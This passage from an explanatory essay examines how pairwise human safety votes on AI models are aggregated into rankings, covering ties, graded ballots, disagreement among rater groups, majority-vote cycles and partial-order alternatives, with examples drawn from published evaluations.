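The interval also looks narrow for a panel of 25 experts. It is about as wide as 4,450 independent votes would give, or nearly 180 per expert. OpenAI normalised the ratings by conversation and user but doesn't say whether the interval allows for differences between experts. If the experts' rates varied with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, that alone would give a margin of error of about four points. The lead would still be clear, but the result would be less precise than it looks.

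An earlier test does report ties. In late 2024, OpenAI asked red teamers, people who deliberately look for a model's failures, to compare the safety of its o1 and GPT-4o models. They could choose the less safe model, rate the two equally safe, or say they didn't know. OpenAI counted only conversations in which the red teamers saw at least one unsafe answer. The red teamers rated o1 safer in 59.75% of these and GPT-4o safer in 28.48%, and 11.76% were ties.

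So ties were far rarer than in HUMAINE, and o1 would have stayed ahead even if the experts had been forced to choose and had picked GPT-4o in every tie. But some comparisons must have been easy because only one answer was unsafe. If half the comparisons were of this kind and none of those tied, the tie rate for two harmful answers would be about 24%. OpenAI would need to publish that rate separately to show how often experts can tell two harmful answers apart.

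The two system cards also give Cohen's *h*, a measure of effect size, as 0.61 for gpt-5-thinking's lead and 0.319 for o1's. This roughly twofold difference probably comes from the calculation, since o1 won a larger share of the decisive votes (68%, against 65% for gpt-5-thinking) and applying the standard formula to o1's published shares gives 0.64.

For o3-mini, OpenAI (2025) had three groups judge conversations with three anonymous models. Voters could again call answers equally safe or say they didn't know, and OpenAI used the Bradley-Terry model to calculate win rates.

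| Who judged the answers | o3-mini over GPT-4o | o1 over GPT-4o | o3-mini over o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person who wrote the prompts | 73.3% | 71.8% | 51.9% |
| Other red teamers | 83.1% | 82.8% | 50.4% |
| A data-labelling company | 82.4% | 82.4% | 49.9% |

All three groups placed GPT-4o well behind, but o3-mini's lead over it grew from about 175 Elo points to 277 when other red teamers judged the conversations. These judges may have relied more on whether a model refused, since GPT-4o refused 34.2% of requests, compared with 56% for o3-mini and 63.5% for o1. Refusal rates don't fully explain the scores, though, because o1 refused more often than o3-mini but scored about the same.

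More recent OpenAI reports also describe tests that don't compare one model with another. *GPT-5.5 Instant*, a 2026 system card, scores responses to sophisticated attacks by whether they meaningfully facilitate harm. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* still compares successive models, reporting that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests, including some from human red teaming.

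### What clinicians' votes measured

A medical study shows more clearly what can decide a vote when safety doesn't. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 comparisons of answers from 13 AI models. More than 730 clinicians in over 28 countries took part on the evaluation platform MOOVE. The 9,236 prompts covered 76 specialties and ranged from short clinical questions to detailed patient histories.

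Clinicians saw two answers without the models' names and chose the better one. They also scored each answer from −2 to +2 on criteria such as harmlessness and accuracy, where a negative score meant the answer could mislead or endanger someone. Because the same clinician did both, the team could check in 5,162 comparisons whether clinicians preferred the answer they had scored as more harmless.

| Harmlessness score of the preferred answer | Share of comparisons |
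|---|---|
| Higher than the other answer's | 54.0% |
| The same | 42.0% |
| Lower | 4.0% |

Elhassan and colleagues stress that the preferred answer was no better on harmlessness in 46.0% of votes. In most of those votes, clinicians gave both answers the same harmlessness score. When the scores differed, they preferred the more harmless answer 93% of the time. The larger problem for a safety ranking is the 42% of votes that named a winner between two answers with the same score.

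Something else must have decided those votes. Winning answers tended to be longer, and long answers also failed on harmlessness more often, although harder cases may explain part of that. The team then tried to predict all the votes from different features and measured the fit with pseudo-R², where zero means no better than guessing. Length, clarity and completeness together gave a pseudo-R² of 0.588, slightly higher than the 0.551 for accuracy and harmlessness. Whether a model refused or urged the person to seek care made almost no difference.

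Using all the features together gave 0.731, far less than the sum of 0.588 and 0.551, so the features overlap heavily. Completeness can also be a matter of safety, since an answer that leaves out a warning sign is dangerous. The small gap between 0.588 and 0.551 therefore doesn't show that clinicians cared more about presentation.

These votes are only a rough guide to how clinicians would vote if forced to pick the safer answer, because they were choosing the better one. A five-point scale also hides small differences, so some of the 42% who voted for a tie might have seen one answer as slightly safer if the ballot had asked. If 42% of votes were real ties and A won 60% of the rest, the formula shows that A would lose its lead if it won fewer than 36% of the forced votes on those ties.

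Elhassan and colleagues propose an adjusted ranking that reverses a vote when the clinician preferred an answer they had scored as less harmless or less accurate. They report that this changes the order of the models considerably. In the sample above, it would reverse at most about 6% of votes and leave the 42% unchanged. An evaluator ranking models on harmlessness could instead count equal scores as ties.

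The team also compares the ranking with each model's failure rate (the share of scores at −1 or below). GPT-OSS 120B ranked first by preference but had a harmlessness failure rate of 18.0%, while Llama 3.3 70B ranked near the bottom with a rate of 6.8%. Failure rates are weaker evidence than the votes because the models didn't all answer the same cases. The share of answers that failed on either harmlessness or accuracy ranged from zero in general surgery to 89.9% for heart tracings, so the mix of cases could easily change a model's failure rate.

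### A refusal against a partial answer

Expertise alone can't settle which of two borderline answers is safer, because "safer" can mean several things. Suppose someone has taken diazepam, a sedative, every night for a year and wants to stop this week. Model A declines to give medical advice. Model B warns that stopping suddenly can cause seizures and urges the person to see a doctor, then outlines how they might reduce the dose gradually.

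| Question on the ballot | Likely winner | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which answer contains less information that someone could misuse? | A | It contains none. |
| Which answer leaves this person in less danger? | B | Without the warning, they may stop suddenly. |
| Which answer would cause less harm if everyone with this question read it? | Unclear | The warning would protect some people, but others might follow the outline without seeing a doctor. |

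If voters are asked only which answer is safer, each has to choose one of these questions to answer, as the voters in the sleeping-pill example did, and the ranking mixes votes on different questions.

The wording of the ballot can decide the whole ranking. Suppose A and B are evenly matched on 80% of prompts, and the other 20% are like the diazepam question. If voters are asked about information that someone could misuse and all pick A on those prompts, A gets 60% of all votes and leads by 70 Elo points. If they are asked about danger to the person and all pick B, A gets 40% and trails by 70 points, even though both models' answers are the same as before.

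Under the BeaverTails guidelines, a bare refusal is safe, but a safe answer with more advice, facts and guidance ranks above it. B should therefore win if the annotator labels its outline safe. If the annotator labels it unsafe, A must win, because every safe answer ranks above every unsafe one. The order depends on the safety label, which annotators disagree about nearly one time in five.

OpenAI's red teamers sometimes rated o1 less safe than GPT-4o because o1 had refused tersely, without explanations or resources. In other cases, o1 had given too much detail in response to risky requests, such as how to attach a rope for rock climbing. A ballot that automatically favours either refusals or helpful detail would therefore fail to record one of these problems.

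Evaluators should therefore name the harm they want people to judge. They could ask separately about danger to the person asking and danger to others. Most of the danger in the diazepam question is to the person asking, while for a question about weapons it is mostly to others, and there is a much stronger case that a refusal is safer.

### Asking how much safer

A graded ballot lets people say how much safer one model's answer is than the other's. The options might be "A much safer", "A slightly safer", "about the same", "B slightly safer" and "B much safer". Someone who thinks one answer is slightly safer can then say so without casting the same vote as someone who has seen one model give working instructions for a bomb.

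The Rao-Kupper model extends naturally to this ballot by adding a second threshold. Let *d* be the difference in strength between A and B. A voter's impression has to pass η₁ to count as slightly safer and η₂ to count as much safer:

$$\begin{aligned}
P(A \text{ slightly or much safer}) &= \frac{1}{1+e^{-(d-\eta_1)}} \\
P(A \text{ much safer}) &= \frac{1}{1+e^{-(d-\eta_2)}}
\end{aligned}$$

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the chance of "A slightly safer". Changing the sign of *d* gives the chances for B, and the remaining probability is the chance of a tie. If *d* is 0.5 and the thresholds are 0.5 and 2, the five options get about 18%, 32%, 23%, 19% and 8% of the votes, in the order above. Statisticians call this an ordinal model because it uses the order of the options without assuming that the steps between them are equal.

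When Ameli and colleagues dropped ties or split them between the two sides, the Bradley-Terry model's predicted win rates differed noticeably from the actual ones. Giving each option its own probability avoids this problem.

Another way to extend the Davidson model is to give each grade its own weight. In the simplest version, "much safer" counts as two steps and "slightly safer" as one. The choice between the two extensions can change which AI model ranks first.

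| | Much safer | Slightly safer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for A | 100 | 500 | 600 |
| Votes for B | 300 | 100 | 400 |

Ignoring the grades puts A ahead by 70 Elo points. The extended Davidson model rates the two equally, because each has 700 steps in its favour. The extended Rao-Kupper model puts B ahead by about 23 points. B loses more often than it wins, but it usually loses by a little and wins by a lot. This could happen if A gives slightly better warnings on most questions but occasionally explains how to hurt someone.

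Neither extension fits these votes well. The Rao-Kupper version predicts that about 290 people would call A slightly safer, but 500 did. An evaluator should therefore publish the table and decide openly how many small improvements make up for one serious failure. The ordinal model's thresholds also set this trade-off, but less visibly.

Grades also vary between people, since one voter's "slightly" may be another's "much". Giving voters a few example pairs for each grade would help. A graded comparison still doesn't show how harmful either answer is on its own, but PKU-SafeRLHF's severity levels could provide that information.

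Severity is also different from confidence. BeaverTails asked annotators how certain they were about their rankings, but someone can be certain that one of two bomb recipes is slightly less detailed and unsure which of two drug doses is safer, even though the wrong dose could kill. Weighting votes only by certainty would make the first judgement count more, so an evaluator who wants to find the most dangerous failures also needs to ask how much safer one answer is than the other.

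## A tie is not the same as a disagreement

Suppose 100 people compare models A and B for safety, and all 100 vote for a tie. Another 100 compare models C and D. Fifty are sure that C is safer, and the other fifty are sure that D is. Under the half-win rule, every model gets 50 points, so the gap is zero for both pairs.

The Davidson model also gives both pairs a gap of zero. They differ only in the tie parameter, ν, which is zero for the split vote and grows without limit when everyone ties. But fitting a single ν to all 200 votes gives a value of 2, and the model then wrongly predicts 50 ties for each pair. Giving each pair its own tie parameter would preserve the difference, but readers who saw only the strengths would still miss it.

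Collecting more votes makes the problem worse. With 100 votes, the gap between C and D has a margin of error of about 68 Elo points, so readers can at least see that the estimate is uncertain. With 10,000 votes, the margin falls to 7 points, and an analyst could confidently report that C and D are equally safe even though no voter judged them equally safe.

When voters split evenly on a safety question, each half may have noticed a real danger. Suppose a 16-year-old asks whether to tell their religious parents that they are gay. Model C advises waiting until they have somewhere else to live, while model D encourages them to tell their parents this weekend. Voters who have known a teenager thrown out of home see the danger in D's answer. Others worry more that months of secrecy could harm the teenager's mental health. If this split looks like a tie, the developers have no reason to reread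 either answer.

The group that sees a harm may also be small. If D's answer contains an insult that only 10 voters in 100 recognise, and the other 90 call a tie, the half-win rule gives C a lead of just 35 points.

### Split votes in real data

Split votes are common even when people can call a tie. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs of answers. Four people judged each pair. In about 39% of pairs, people disagreed about which answer was better, not counting pairs where every preference was slight. In 11%, each answer had someone who significantly preferred it.

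Most of the disagreements came from matters of taste, such as how long an answer should be. But in a sample from MultiPref, 16% involved safety and 20% a choice between two refusals. One prompt asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer said there weren't any, and the other listed some.

The team also trained a reward model, which predicts the answers people prefer, by fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to majority votes. When people agreed on a winner, the model gave the answer it scored higher a 79% chance of winning on average. When most people had called a tie, it still gave one answer a 66% chance. Its predictions for split votes looked much like those for agreed preferences. When Zhang and colleagues predicted a range of scores for each answer instead, split votes became easier to tell from agreed ones (the AUC rose by 0.16). A leaderboard could similarly publish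 the amount of disagreement beside each gap.

An even split can mean that people hold opposing views or that they are guessing at random. Asking the same people again helps to tell which. People with a firm view should repeat their vote, while guessers will repeat theirs only half the time. If 90% of people repeat their votes, about 80% have a firm view and 20% are guessing. The second vote has to come late enough that people have forgotten the first.

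### Do different people see different harms?

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues at Google (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, asked 123 people in the US to rate the safety of the same 350 conversations, in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into giving an unsafe answer. Removing 19 careless raters left 104 ratings of each conversation. About 60% of all ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". Disagreement remained high, and the team warned that it couldn't fully separate sincere differences from mistakes and poor questions.

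In a later study, *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) asked 637 people from 30 groups, defined by age, gender and ethnicity, how harmful they found 1,000 AI-generated images. Agreement was only 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, although the team had deliberately chosen images that divided earlier raters. The probability that a woman gave a higher harm score than a man was 0.55, and the probability that a Black rater gave a higher score than a White rater was 0.57. When the team asked how harmful other people would find the images, these probabilities fell to 0.52 and 0.53. The wording of a ballot could therefore change how much groups appear to disagree.

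In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate answers to questions about gender. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. People who rated the same answer gave different scores 85.3% of the time, but on a five-point scale people who broadly agree will often pick neighbouring numbers.

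A person's background explains only a little of this disagreement. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI model from 0 to 100. Traits such as education, politics and experience of online abuse explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of traits, while features of the requests explained 27%. People disagreed most about requests of intermediate to high harm, such as a question about which objects academic studies of self-harm mention most often.

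All these studies except MultiPref asked people to rate items one at a time, so some of the differences may only be in strictness, which a pairwise vote would remove. The order changes only when groups object to different things. Li and colleagues found small effects of this kind, such as people's politics and ethnicity affecting how much weight they gave to harm to children.

Rastogi and colleagues also simulated panels of five raters. Out of 450 images chosen to test for bias, panels of Black, Latinx or South Asian raters each flagged 24 to 28 for bias that panels of everyone else would probably have passed. That is only about 6%, and stricter standards might explain some of the difference. But if one AI model produced most of those images, a panel without these raters could rank it too high.

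### Facts, severity and values

What an evaluator should do about a split vote depends on what people disagree about.

| Disagreement about | Example | What the evaluator could do |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | One voter knows that honey can give a baby botulism, and the other doesn't. | Show both voters the medical evidence and ask again. |
| Severity | Both know that a five-day fast can make someone faint, but only one thinks that is serious. | Agree on examples of minor and serious harm. |
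| Values | Both expect a guide to safer drug use to prevent some overdoses and encourage some drug use. They disagree about whether a model should provide it. | Publish the split, or decide openly whose view to follow. |

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) makes a related distinction between three causes of disagreement. Some annotators misunderstand the task, for instance by judging the user's request instead of the model's answer, and need better training. Some disagree because a rule is vague and needs rewriting. Others have different values, which neither training nor clearer rules will change. A majority vote hides which of these caused the disagreement.

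Their method learns a simple rule for each annotator from that person's past labels. Software first marks which of 483 concepts, such as ammunition, appear in each text, without judging whether they are harmful. So if two annotators read the same passage about ammunition and only one objects, the difference must lie in how they judge it. For AI annotators, the rules correctly predicted more than 80% of labels.

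This separates what a text contains from how people judge it, but it doesn't separate their knowledge from their values. An annotator who has never heard of infant botulism and one who considers the risk negligible would both get a rule that gives honey no weight, so the evaluator would have to ask them why honey didn't affect their judgements.

### Giving each judge their own parameters

Another approach is to build differences between judges into the ranking model. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, add a reliability parameter, γ, for each judge to the Bradley-Terry model:

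$$P(\text{judge } k \text{ picks } A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma_k (s_A - s_B)}}$$

With a gap of 0.405, a judge with a γ of 1 picks A 60% of the time, as in the ordinary model. A judge with a γ of 2 picks A 69% of the time, and a judge with a γ of 0 guesses. In simulations, ignoring these differences made the confidence intervals narrow around the wrong answer as votes accumulated.

The method was designed for AI judges and doesn't handle ties. It would also be risky for human votes on safety, because γ measures how closely a judge's votes match the fitted ranking, not whether the judge is right. Suppose 10 voters in 100 recognise a harm that the others miss, and consistently rank the AI models in the opposite order. Since γ can't be negative, the best fit pushes theirs towards zero, and their votes count as noise.

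*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) allows judges to disagree about the order of the AI models. The models judge each other's answers against written principles, such as a definition of kindness. Each judge has a set of weights, called a lens, and each AI model has a score on several underlying qualities. An AI model's strength for a given judge is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by that judge's weight. These strengths go into the Davidson formula, with a separate tie parameter for each judge.

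Suppose there are two qualities, which correspond to protecting privacy and giving sound medical advice. AI model A scores 1 on privacy and 0 on medical advice, and B scores 0 on privacy and 1 on medical advice. A judge who cares only about privacy puts A ahead by 1 and picks it in 73% of decisive votes. A judge who cares only about medical advice puts B ahead by the same amount. If each AI model had only a single strength, A and B would look equal.

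The researchers also tried their method on seven people, including some of themselves, who each gave about 400 verdicts on kindness. People called ties much more often than the AI judges did. Across both groups, the tie parameters ranged from 0.37 to 7.54, which correspond to tie rates of 16% to 79% for equally matched models. Chang and colleagues report that people's scores differed from each other about as much as from the AI judges' scores, with an average distance of 0.313 in both cases. But the formula they give for the average between people includes each person's distance of zero from themselves. Without those zeros, the average would be about 0.37, so people differed from each other somewhat more than from the AI judges.

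Personal tie parameters would be useful for human safety votes because they separate a person's habit of calling ties from how close two models are. But estimating them takes many votes from each person, and HUMAINE collected only about one comparison per person. With so few votes, an analyst would have to assume that most people's tie parameters are close to the average.

Two other parts of EigenBench would transfer less well to human judges. It shows each pair to the judge in both orders and records a tie if the judge's choice depends on the order. People would remember the first showing, and the recorded ties would mix indifference with guesswork. EigenBench also gives more weight to judges whose own answers score well. Human voters don't have such a score, so someone would have to decide how much each person's vote should count.

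### The case against a single strength

*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) argues that giving each model a single Bradley-Terry strength can misrepresent people who want different things. Its example has six AI models, *a* to *f*. In one population, 60% of people rank them from *a* down to *f*, and 40% rank them in the opposite order. In another, opinions are more mixed, but everyone's favourite is *a*, *b* or *c*. For every pair, 60% of people in each population prefer the model that comes earlier in the alphabet, so Bradley-Terry ranks the models from *a* to *f* both times.

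If each person tries only the top three models, everyone in the mixed population finds their favourite, but 40% of people in the divided population find only the three models they like least.

The researchers propose a standard called local stability, which requires that no more than 1/*k* of people prefer any one excluded model to all of the top *k* models on a leaderboard. With three models the limit is a third, so a top three of *a*, *b* and *c* fails in the divided population, where 40% prefer *f* to all three. Moving *f* up to third place solves the problem.

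Their algorithm works in rounds. It picks a small set of models that suits many people, then repeats the process for those who don't yet have a model they like. The mathematical guarantee is weak, since it allows the share of dissatisfied people to reach about 16/*k* for a list of *k* models, which is no limit for lists of 16 or fewer. The algorithm did much better in simulations, where Haghtalab and colleagues used Arena data to simulate people whose preferences varied with the type of prompt. The Bradley-Terry ranking failed to meet the standard for the top four and top five models when people in each cluster mostly agreed, while the new rankings met it for lists of every length.

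This method would be hard to use for safety votes as they stand. It assumes that everyone can rank all the models without ties. It also needs several votes from each person, on pairs chosen as that person votes, so existing votes can't be used.

The aim also suits rankings of taste better than rankings of safety. In the divided population, moving *f* into the top three helps the 40% who like it best. But if people were ranking safety, the list of the three safest models would include the one that 60% consider the most dangerous. The standard does little for small groups, too. If 10% of people see a harm that everyone else misses, the standard guarantees them nothing until the list has more than ten models.

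### When majority votes run in a circle

Sometimes no ranking can agree with the majority on every pair. Suppose voters fall into three equal groups, each worried about a different harm.

| Main concern | Safest | Middle | Least safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | A | B | C |
| Privacy | B | C | A |
| Insults | C | A | B |

The first and third groups judge A safer than B, so A beats B by two to one. B beats C and C beats A by the same margin. Each voter is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. This is Condorcet's paradox, named after the French philosopher who described it in the 18th century. Any ranking of the three will put one model above another that two thirds of voters consider safer.

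The Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same strength, because each wins half of its votes overall. It therefore predicts an even split for every pair, although the real splits are all 67 to 33. The leaderboard would look the same if every vote had been a tie. Even if 65% of each group's votes on every pair were ties, the decisive votes would still split two to one, so the circle would remain.

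An analyst might mistake a cycle for careless voting. Using Huang, Sun and Yang's filter for cycles on these votes could then remove the evidence that people are worried about different harms.

### What to publish instead of one ranking

The most direct solution is to rank the models separately for each group. This removes the circle in the example above, where the members of each group share a concern. But surveys usually group people by age, gender or ethnicity, and people in such groups often disagree with each other. Within the groups that Ali and colleagues compared, agreement on toxicity was only 0.33 to 0.44. People in narrower groups can agree more. Rastogi and colleagues found that young Black raters agreed with each other about 1.4 times as much as with everyone else, while for young raters as a whole the ratio was close to one.

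Testing within narrow groups takes many votes, though. At a 65% tie rate, detecting a 55-to-45 split takes 2,240 votes, so testing one pair of models in 30 groups would take about 67,000. HUMAINE's demographic adjustments need fewer votes because they assume that groups differ only slightly. Asking separately about privacy, medical advice and other harms would often be cheaper, and it would show the disagreement in the example directly.

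Trained experts are the obvious choice when people disagree about facts, but they can miss problems. In DICES, safety experts and the majority of raters disagreed on 34% of conversations. In 30%, only the experts saw a problem, and in 4% only the majority did. The experts also set the rating guidelines, so this shows that they applied the rules more strictly but doesn't show that they were always right. In another study, by Rastogi and colleagues, raters trained in safety policy often passed images that a more diverse panel considered biased.

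Experts may also disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI answers to questions about mental health. They used the same instructions, but their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 depending on the quality they were rating, below a common minimum of 0.40. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Interviews suggested that one put safety first, another cared more about keeping the person engaged, and the third paid more attention to culture. Three people are too few to show how common such differences are among psychiatrists. But if a panel includes only one of these three, its ranking will depend on which one the evaluator hired.

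A third option is a partial order, which ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. One rule would rank a model above another only if a large enough majority considers it safer. To rule out a circle of three models, that majority has to be more than two thirds. If more than two thirds of people supported each step of the circle, fewer than a third would withhold support from any one step, so at least one person would have to support all three, which no consistent person can do. By the same argument, ruling out a circle of 28 models requires majorities of more than 27/28, or about 96%, which few pairs would reach.

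A more practical rule puts one model above another only when every group ranks it higher. This can't produce a circle, since a group that ranks A above B and B above C must also rank A above C. The table applies the rule to two groups of 100 voters.

| Pair | First group | Second group | Half-win gap | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 to 3, 94 ties | 3 to 3, 94 ties | 0 | Agreed tie |
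| C and D | 45 to 5, 50 ties | 5 to 45, 50 ties | 0 | Split |
| E and F | 40 to 10, 50 ties | 35 to 15, 50 ties | 89 Elo points | E is safer |

The evaluator should say why a pair of models is unranked. Arena treats some models as tied, but only because their scores are too uncertain to separate. More votes could break that kind of tie, but they could not resolve the split between C and D.

The rule's drawback is that any one group can block a ranking, so the more groups an evaluator includes, the fewer pairs of models can be ranked. A developer could also describe a model as "not ranked below" its rivals even if one group found it much more dangerous. Publishing each group's votes would make that disagreement harder to hide. A company choosing between C and D would still have to decide which group's judgement matters more for the model's users.
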